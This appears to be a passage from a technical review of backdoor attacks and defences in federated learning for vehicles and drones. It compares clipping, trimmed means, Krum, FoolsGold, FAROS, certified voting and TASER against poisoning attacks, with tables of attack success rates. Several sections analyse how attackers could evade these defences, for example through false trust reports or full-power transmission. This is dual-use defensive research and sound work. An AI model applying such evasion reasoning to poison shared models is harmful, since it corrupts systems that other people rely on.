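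The server then inspects the six separate updates one network layer at a time, because a malicious update that looks normal as a whole may stand out in a single layer. In each layer, it sorts the updates into two clusters and uses the sum from the trusted clients as a reference to decide which cluster is more likely to be honest. It accepts a client that passes in at least 60% of the layers. Clients also gain reputation by being accepted, and after some initial rounds the server drops those whose reputation is well below the median.

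Ma and colleagues tested four attacks. Bounded scaling enlarges malicious updates while keeping their length within a normal range. Two others keep malicious updates close to honest ones in distance or in direction, and Neurotoxin concentrates them in parameters that honest clients rarely change. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without and with the defence. The radio task classifies signals into 11 types, and the news task sorts articles into four topics.

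| Attack | Radio signals | News articles | CIFAR-10, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded scaling | 100% → 12.7% | 100% → 22.1% | 98.1% → 10.8% |
| Limited distance | 84.1% → 10.8% | 100% → 23.7% | 81.8% → 10.3% |
| Limited direction | 69.6% → 9.6% | 100% → 18.4% | 70.0% → 10.1% |
| Neurotoxin | 99.9% → 12.3% | 68.5% → 21.9% | 77.9% → 11.4% |

Without the defence, bounded scaling had an ASR of 95.5% to 100% across the four settings, with the lowest value coming from a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The attacks changed main-task accuracy by at most about five percentage points without the defence.

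With the defence, the ASR is close to what guessing would give, which is 9.1% for the radio signals, 25% for the news articles and 10% for CIFAR-10. The defence therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the backdoor, although Ma and colleagues don't report the ASR of a model trained without an attack. Accuracy fell only slightly for images and radio signals. For news articles, it fell from 90.4% without an attack to between 85.5% and 88.1% with the defence.

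They also compared other defences and reduced versions of their own, using the smaller CIFAR-10 network. The table shows the ASR.

| Defence | Bounded scaling | Limited distance | Limited direction | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| FedSAC | 96.9% | 87.3% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Lower weights for less trusted clients | 89.5% | 54.5% | 45.2% | 31.9% |
| Trust score from length only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 46.4% | 10.9% |
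| Trust score from direction only | 11.2% | 10.8% | 62.8% | 16.1% |
| Trust score from concentration only | 10.8% | 9.7% | 10.9% | 54.0% |
| Inspection of the whole update instead of layers | 11.6% | 10.3% | 11.6% | 62.1% |
| Full Trust-Then-Inspect | 10.9% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 11.2% |

Every version that used only one statistic failed against at least one attack. The full method's results may be somewhat optimistic, because Ma and colleagues chose each statistic's weight in simulations under "representative attack conditions". If those conditions included the same four attacks, a new kind of attack could be more effective.

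FedSAC gave almost no protection. This supports the doubt about comparing groups with a clean reference, but the test was also hard for FedSAC. The server formed five groups of four clients and kept the best three. While the grouping was still random, only about one group in five would have had no malicious client, so the server would usually have kept at least two contaminated groups. The defence with lower weights, which Ma and colleagues label "BEV", gives trusted, suspicious and rejected clients weights of 1, 0.1 and 0. It differs from the full-power scheme of Fan and colleagues, so its results don't show how full-power transmission affects a backdoor.

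When Ma and colleagues increased the number of malicious clients, the ASR rose noticeably only once that number was very large and approached 100% only when almost all clients were malicious. Trusting fewer clients and inspecting more generally lowered the ASR. This is partly because a server that trusts ten of 20 clients must trust at least one malicious client if more than ten are malicious, however good the scores are. If it trusts only six, this becomes unavoidable only when more than 14 are malicious.

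These tests don't show how the strength of an undefended backdoor depends on the compromised client rate (CCR) or the poisoned data rate (PDR). All the undefended results are for a CCR of 30%, and the study doesn't report the PDR. It also doesn't report settings for fading, noise or transmit power, so the experiments test what the server can do when it sees only a sum, but not what happens when a compromised client transmits too strongly. They also don't measure the backdoor's lifespan, because the attack never stops.

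### Can the server trust the reports?

The trust score depends on statistics that the clients calculate themselves. Ma and colleagues assume that attackers can shape their updates to produce good statistics, but can't report statistics that don't match the update. They propose a "trusted or authenticated reporting interface" to prevent false reports.

Authentication alone would not be enough, because an authenticated client can still send a false number. Assuming that clients report true values is reasonable if an attacker can change only the training data, since the unmodified training program would still report correctly. But the attackers in this study control the whole training process. To prevent false reports, each device would need a protected component that calculates the statistics and ensures that the radio transmits the update they describe.

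The server can recalculate the statistics for clients that upload separately, but not for the trusted clients, whose updates it receives only as a sum. A client that gains trust by reporting false statistics therefore avoids the check that would expose it.

False reports could make the defence harmful. Without any defence, the malicious share of the final average would be 30%. If all six malicious clients got into the trusted group of ten, they would make up 60% of the sum used as the reference for everyone else. The malicious share of the final average would then be 6/16, or 37.5%, if the server accepted all six honest clients it inspected, and 60% if it rejected them all.

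The other schemes also rely on honest reports. In Fan and colleagues' system, clients report the mean and variance of their updates so that everyone can use a common scale. Fan and colleagues assume that attackers report these values truthfully because false ones would stand out when all clients have IID data, but that might not hold for non-IID data. In FedSAC, clients report the length of their gradients, which affects the weights the server assigns to them.

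### Do larger systems resist backdoors better?

Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that large over-the-air systems withstand some attacks better than small ones with the same share of malicious clients. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 or 100 clients and tested two attacks, one that added random errors to the labels and one that replaced each label $i$ with $9-i$. Accuracy fell much less with 100 clients, and training remained stable even when 60% of them were malicious.

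Part of the difference may arise because the smaller system had far less data. Zhu and colleagues divided the training set among 100 clients and used only the first 20 for the smaller system. When 60% of clients were malicious, the large system had 40 honest clients and the small one had eight.

The result probably doesn't carry over to backdoors. Larger systems benefit because independent disturbances, such as each car's fading and random label errors, cancel out, and because the noise at the receiver is spread over more clients. Backdoored updates don't cancel out, since they all push the model towards the same answer to the same trigger. If 10% of clients are compromised and everyone transmits as agreed, their combined weight averages 10% whether there are 20 clients or 100. Less noise might even help the backdoor, and more compromised cars would supply a greater variety of poisoned images.

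A larger system does help if the attacker can compromise only a fixed number of clients. Two compromised cars are 10% of 20 but only 2% of 100. Channel inversion removes some of this benefit, because the weight of a full-power attacker relative to an honest client increases as the system grows. Two cars attacking at full power would have an effective share of about 30% among 20 clients and 15% among 100.

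Zhu and colleagues argue that large systems don't need channel inversion, since fading averages out across many clients. In their scheme, clients compensate only for the loss of signal strength with distance, which changes slowly. This removes an attacker's advantage from another client's momentary fade, but not the advantage of being close to the base station. In open country, where amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, a car 250 metres away needs to transmit at only a quarter of the amplitude of a car 1 km away for their signals to arrive equally strong. If the distant car is already at full power, a compromised car at 250 metres can make its update count four times as much as it should by transmitting at full power too.

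## Defences and the compromised client rate they tolerate

When clients upload separately, the server can examine each update before averaging. It can limit how far one client moves the shared model, replace the average with a statistic that a minority of clients can't control, or search for updates that are unusual or suspiciously alike. It can also train several models on different groups of clients and combine their predictions by vote. For most of these defences, the limit is on the round share (the fraction of clients in a round that are compromised) rather than the compromised client rate (CCR). Many also weaken at a low poisoned data rate (PDR), because a lightly poisoned update looks much like one from an honest client.

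### Limiting each client's influence

The size limit described earlier is usually called norm clipping. With a limit of $\tau$, the server replaces each update with

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$ is the update's length. With $\tau = 4$, the server halves an update of length 8. The attacker's maximum influence grows in proportion to the round share, so clipping does not suddenly fail at any particular share.

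Clipping stops model replacement, but Wan and colleagues note that it works less well against triggers than against label flipping, because a trigger changes the update's length less. At a low poisoned data rate, the update may not reach the clipping limit.

Some servers also add random noise after clipping, a technique from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide any one client's contribution. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) describes an experiment in which this defence failed to stop a backdoor. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST with IID data and a CCR of 10%, and the attacker wanted the model to classify sandals with a small plus sign as sneakers. Compromised clients altered half of their sandal images. Since sandals are a tenth of the data, the PDR was only 5%. Honest updates had a length of about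 6, so the clipping limit of 4 shortened even those, but the attack success rate (ASR), measured on sandals, was still 100%.

Their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 in each of about 1.2 million parameters, so its total length was about 4.4, longer than any clipped update. But random noise spreads over all directions, and its component in the backdoor's direction was typically only about 0.004. Much stronger noise might hide the backdoor, but it would also damage the main task.

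Packet loss on radio links makes it harder to set a limit on update length. If the system doesn't resend lost packets and the server fills the gaps with zeros, an update that loses a random 20% of its parameters keeps about 89% of its length. A limit based on complete updates is then slightly too loose for clients with poor connections.

### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

To compute a trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately, removes the $b$ highest and the $b$ lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose nine honest cars send values from −0.4 to +0.4 in steps of 0.1, which average zero, and one compromised car sends +5. The plain average is 0.5. Trimming one value at each end removes −0.4 and +5, and the other eight average 0.05.

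Suppose four cars are compromised and send +5, while the six honest ones send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Trimming one value at each end leaves three values of +5 and a mean of 1.91. To remove every +5, the server has to trim four values at each end, which leaves only 0.2 and 0.3. The table also shows what happens if the compromised cars are lightly poisoned and send values within the honest range.

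| Compromised cars out of ten | Value each one sends | Plain average | One trimmed per end | Four trimmed per end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | +0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | +5 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 0.25 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The trimmed mean stays within the range of honest values if $b$, the number of values trimmed from each end, is at least the number of attackers. The server therefore needs an upper bound on the number of attackers, and this bound must be below half the clients in the round, or trimming would leave no values. With ten clients, trimming four values from each end gives the median.

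In the last row, trimming helps the attacker because the server removes the low honest values that would have offset the compromised ones. The result is 0.25 instead of 0.12. This may partly explain why the median did so badly in Ozdayi and colleagues' experiments. At the same 5% PDR, the median left the ASR at 100%. On handwritten digits with non-IID data, the ASR was 82.3%, compared with 21.1% for a model trained without an attack.

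Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Compromised clients with the same goal may send almost identical updates, so if the score counts only five neighbours, six such clients would score near zero and the server would choose one of their updates. To prevent this, the server has to count at least as many neighbours as there are attackers, and each honest client needs that many honest neighbours. Both conditions can hold only if honest clients are a majority of the round. At a low poisoned data rate, Krum may select a poisoned update from a car with typical data over an honest one from a car with unusual data, such as the car on mountain roads.

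Ozdayi and colleagues propose a robust learning rate, in which clients vote on the direction of each parameter's change. For each parameter, the server adds +1 for every client whose update increases it and −1 for every client whose update decreases it. If the absolute value of the total is at least a threshold $\theta$, the server applies the average change. Otherwise it applies that change in the opposite direction. With ten cars and $\theta = 4$, the server applies the average change after a vote of seven to three and reverses its direction after a vote of six to four.

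Ozdayi and colleagues write that $\theta$ should be greater than the number of attackers and no greater than the number of honest clients, which again requires an honest majority. In the test where the median and clipping with noise had both failed, this rule reduced the ASR to 0%, and main-task accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. A low PDR therefore doesn't defeat every defence. The rule slows training, so they suggest switching it on only near the end.

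### When a round has a compromised majority

An honest majority among all clients doesn't guarantee an honest majority in every round. When ten of 100 cars are selected at random for each round, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that most of those selected are honest.

| CCR | Chance of five or more compromised cars | Chance of six or more | Expected rounds with six or more, out of 500 |
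|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07% | 0.003% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2 |
| 30% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 19 |
| 40% | 36.1% | 15.4% | 77 |

With five compromised cars, honest cars are no longer a majority, and with six, compromised cars are the majority. In such a round, the attacker can move the median arbitrarily far, so one round may be enough for model replacement unless the server also clips updates.

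Selecting more clients helps if the CCR is well below one half. When the server selects 20 of 200 clients, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the chance of a compromised majority falls from 0.4% to 0.025% at a CCR of 20%, but only from 15.4% to 11.5% at a CCR of 40%. Selection by channel quality can raise the chance of a compromised majority. If each compromised car is three times as likely as an honest one to be among the ten selected, that chance rises from 0.003% to roughly 1% at a CCR of 10%.

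A threshold also has to allow for fluctuations in the number of compromised clients selected each round. In their experiment with non-IID digits, Ozdayi and colleagues selected about 34 of 3,383 clients per round. They expected three of these to be compromised on average and set the threshold $\theta$ to 7. Random selection would still include seven or more compromised clients in about one round in 20.

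### Unusual updates and suspiciously similar ones

With FoolsGold, the server compares clients' updates over many rounds and gives less weight to those that are too similar. The defence assumes that compromised clients share a goal and therefore push the model in similar directions, while honest clients have different data and differ more. In principle, this works against any number of compromised clients above one, but it fails against a single one because no other client sends similar malicious updates. It also fails when honest clients resemble one another. In the tests by Ozdayi and colleagues, the ASR under FoolsGold was 100% on the IID clothing data and 98.5% on the non-IID digits.

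Clustering defences instead sort the updates into groups and usually keep the largest, so they too need an honest majority in the round. At a low PDR, poisoned and honest updates may end up in the same cluster. If a server checks only one property, attackers who know which one can often adapt their updates to pass, so some defences combine several methods. FLAME, for example, clusters the updates, clips those it keeps and adds noise.

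Hu and colleagues (2026) designed FAROS, a refinement of an earlier defence called Scope, to make small differences between updates easier to detect.

1. The server normalises the updates and raises the size of each entry to a power $\varphi_t$, keeping its sign. This exaggerates differences. Entries of 1 and 0.2 differ by a factor of 5, but their squares differ by a factor of 25.
2. It chooses the power anew in each round:

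$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t}$$

Here $D_t$ is the variance of the updates' distances from their common centre, measured by direction, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The less the distances vary, the stronger the scaling.
3. It finds a core group of clients whose updates are most similar to all the others and averages those updates into a reference point.
4. It keeps a fixed number of updates closest to that point and averages their unscaled versions.

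$D_t$ can be low even when client data is non-IID, although Hu and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a well-hidden attack and a high value as a sign of an obvious attack or non-IID data. If all honest clients have unusual data to about the same degree, their distances from the centre are large but nearly equal, so $D_t$ is low. The server would then apply strong scaling to data for which Hu and colleagues want weak scaling.

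The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with non-IID data. "Constrained" means the attacker keeps the malicious model close to the shared one during training.

| Defence | ASR, model replacement | ASR, constrained attack | ASR, constrained edge-case attack | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 13.9% | 63.7% | 85.2–88.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9% | 26.8% | 56.7% | 83.2–86.5% |
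| Clipping and noise | 19.1% | 24.6% | 15.8% | 72.1–81.3% |
| Scope | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 84.8–86.3% |
| FAROS | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 85.1–86.3% |

Multi-Krum removed the amplified updates of model replacement, but against the constrained attack it did worse than no defence, probably because it discarded honest updates and kept malicious ones. Clipping and noise lowered accuracy by up to 16 points.

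FAROS and Scope clearly outperformed the older methods, but the evidence that FAROS improves on Scope is weaker. For FAROS against the edge-case attack, the paper gives 4.67% in its text but 2.67% in its table. In a separate test of the same attack, FAROS had 4.4% and Scope 6.0%, while each of the two new components alone did worse than Scope. The gap between FAROS and Scope was larger on handwritten digits, where FAROS had 3.8% against this attack and Scope 16.1%. Hu and colleagues take their remaining attack settings from the Scope study without restating the CCR or PDR, so the results don't show how large a CCR FAROS tolerates.

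In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues tested higher rates, compromising 20%, 40% and 60% of 30 clients at a PDR of 50%. Their server runs each client's model on synthetic images, measures how uncertain its predictions are, and keeps the clients whose scores are in the middle 40%. They report that this caught every malicious client at a CCR of 40%.

That is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that backdoored models have higher scores. If the 12 malicious clients had the 12 highest scores, the server would exclude only nine of them. With 18 malicious clients, it would keep nine of them and only three honest ones. The reported success must therefore depend on some malicious scores being unusually low.

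### Certified voting

Voting can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising malicious updates. The server divides the clients into separate groups and trains one model per group. All the models then vote on the class of each image. A compromised client can control at most its own group's vote, whatever its PDR and however much it amplifies its update.

Suppose 14 of 20 models vote "stop", four vote "speed limit 80" and two vote for other signs. The correct answer leads by ten. Each compromised group can take one vote from "stop" and give it to "80", which reduces the lead by two. In general, a prediction is safe from $c$ compromised clients if

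$$\text{lead} \ge 2c$$

where the lead is one vote smaller if a tie would go to the wrong answer. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that the models classify correctly with a large enough lead. With 20 groups, the lead can't exceed 20, so this method can certify at most ten attackers, or nine if ties go against the correct answer. For 100 clients, that is a CCR of 9–10%.

An earlier method, FLCert, assigns clients to groups at random, so if clients have very different data, some groups may lack whole classes and vote badly. *CARVY-FL* (2026) first collects an update from each client after one pass over its data, uses these updates to estimate which clients have similar data, and spreads similar clients over different groups. Its experiments used 100 clients in 20 groups. In the handwritten-digit experiments, each client had 50 images of only two digits.

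| Certified accuracy stays above | Compromised clients tolerated, FLCert | Compromised clients tolerated, CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

Both methods had an accuracy of about 90% without attackers. All clients took part in every round, so the share of compromised clients in each round equalled the CCR, and these limits apply to the CCR itself.

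The paper also tested a real backdoor attack in which compromised clients trained only on triggered images (a PDR of 1) and used model replacement within their groups. An ordinary shared model reached an ASR of nearly 100% with one to three attackers. With eight attackers, the ASR on digits was about 50% lower under *CARVY-FL* than under FLCert. With ten or eleven, *CARVY-FL* was sometimes worse because the test put each attacker in a different group, whereas random assignment placed ten attackers in only 8.7 groups on average.

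The published guarantee covers ordinary test images. An experimenter who wanted to certify images with the trigger would have to add it and measure the lead again, using models trained by honest clients. A yellow square would probably change few votes, but an optimised trigger that works without poisoning could change many. *CARVY-FL* forms its groups from information that clients supply, so a malicious client might influence the grouping, which isn't possible with FLCert's random assignment. Every car would also have to run 20 models, each trained on the data of only about five clients.

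### Drone swarms without a server

In some systems, drones exchange updates directly with neighbours in radio range. *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) argues that most defences don't suit this setting. Each drone sees too few updates to know what is typical, comparing every pair takes too much computing power, and neighbours change too often for a drone to track their reputations.

TASER filters parts of updates instead of rejecting clients. Each drone uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite its parameter changes as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The drone scores each frequency by its strength and consistency across several batches of local data, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and requests only those components from its neighbours. A backdoor can then spread only through frequencies that matter to an honest drone's own task.

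Huang and Yang tested the TASER defence in a simulation of 200 clients, with a compromised client rate of 20% and a poisoned data rate of 30%. TASER kept the attack success rate below 20% on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 5%. The share of frequencies that a drone keeps has to be chosen carefully. When drones kept 10%, the attack success rate was about 15%. Keeping 30% let part of the backdoor survive, and keeping 5% made the model much less accurate.

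These results cover only one CCR, so they don't establish the highest rate the defence can tolerate. The simulation also selected ten clients at random in each round, whereas a real drone's neighbours depend on its position. If a drone flies among compromised ones, the compromised share of its neighbours could be much higher than 20%. It is also uncertain why the method works. Huang and Yang found that hidden backdoors concentrate in the middle frequencies, but these frequencies depend on the order in which the software lists the parameters. Much of that order is arbitrary, so the pattern may not carry over to other networks.

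### The survey's comparison of four defences

Wan and colleagues tested one defence from each training stage on Fashion-MNIST. They used the same attack settings as in their attack comparison, which gives the CCRs below.

| Defence | Attack type | CCR | ASR with defence | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stability | Data poisoning | 10% or 20% | 9.72% | 78.17% |
| Clipping and noise | Data poisoning | 10% or 20% | 6.59% | 86.12% |
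| FoolsGold | Model poisoning | 50% | 1.12% | 89.53% |
| Unlearning | Model poisoning | 50% | 0.24% | 94.76% |

Model stability defences change local training so the model depends less on suspicious examples. Unlearning uses stored updates to rebuild the shared model without the attackers' contributions.

The ASRs fall from top to bottom, but they don't rank the defences because the attacks and CCRs differed. The upper two defences were tested against data poisoning and the lower two against model poisoning, so the table doesn't show how FoolsGold would do against data poisoning or how clipping would do against model replacement, the attack it suits best. FoolsGold relies on finding similar updates, which is much easier when an average of five out of ten clients are malicious than when only one or two are. It failed at a CCR of 10% in the experiments of Ozdayi and colleagues.

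The unlearning result may not be due to unlearning alone, because its settings also include the robust learning rate, clipping and noise. Its accuracy is higher than the 92.92% that Wan and colleagues report for training without an attack, which suggests that the conditions differed. Unlearning also requires the operator to know which clients were malicious, information that is usually available only in experiments.

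### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation protects clients' privacy, but as with over-the-air aggregation, the server learns only the sum of their updates. It therefore cannot use Krum, trimmed means, FoolsGold or FAROS, which all need individual updates. The server cannot clip individual updates either, so clients would have to clip their own, and an attacker who controls a device could skip this step unless the protocol made clients prove the length of their updates.

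Wan and colleagues also list the robust learning rate as incompatible with secure aggregation, but its rule uses only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs. A secure protocol could in principle provide both sums, if it also prevented a client from submitting 1,000 instead of 1 as a sign.

Another option is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and compare the group sums, as in Meta-FL, which the survey describes. Like the grouping used in over-the-air systems, this wastes honest updates. FLCert's voting can work this way because each group needs only its own sum. *CARVY-FL* can't at first, because it needs an individual update from each client to form the groups.

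Defences that run on the client or test the finished model can also work alongside secure aggregation. A defence on the client can help if the attacker has changed only the data, but an attacker who controls the training program can turn it off.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Every defence that rejects or shrinks unusual updates also affects some honest clients. In the *SD-CSFL* tests with 40% of clients compromised, Alharbi and colleagues report that the server wrongly rejected 17% of honest clients, and 20% when the data was more uneven. If the server followed the stated rule, the true figure must be at least one third, because the rule excludes 18 of 30 clients in each round and only 12 are malicious, so at least six of the 18 honest clients are rejected.

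Rejection may also make a client's later updates more unusual. In the main version of *SD-CSFL*, a rejected client doesn't receive the next shared model and keeps training its old one. The model in the car on mountain roads could then drift further from the other clients' models and be rejected again.

Radio scheduling can add to this disadvantage. Suppose the mountain car has a weak signal, so the server selects it half as often as a typical car. If the defence also accepts 60% of its updates, compared with 90% for a typical car, the mountain car contributes a third as many updates as a typical car. That leaves falling-rocks signs even more exposed to a weak backdoor.

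Wan and colleagues point out that researchers have designed client selection and backdoor defences separately, and suggest designing them together. Proportional fairness would give the mountain car more turns. Max-min fairness would go further by giving priority to the client with the least access. Either rule would also stop compromised cars from gaining a larger share of the rounds just because they are close to the base station. However, fairer selection can't help the mountain car if the defence still rejects its updates, so the operator would need to track how often each client's updates enter the average.
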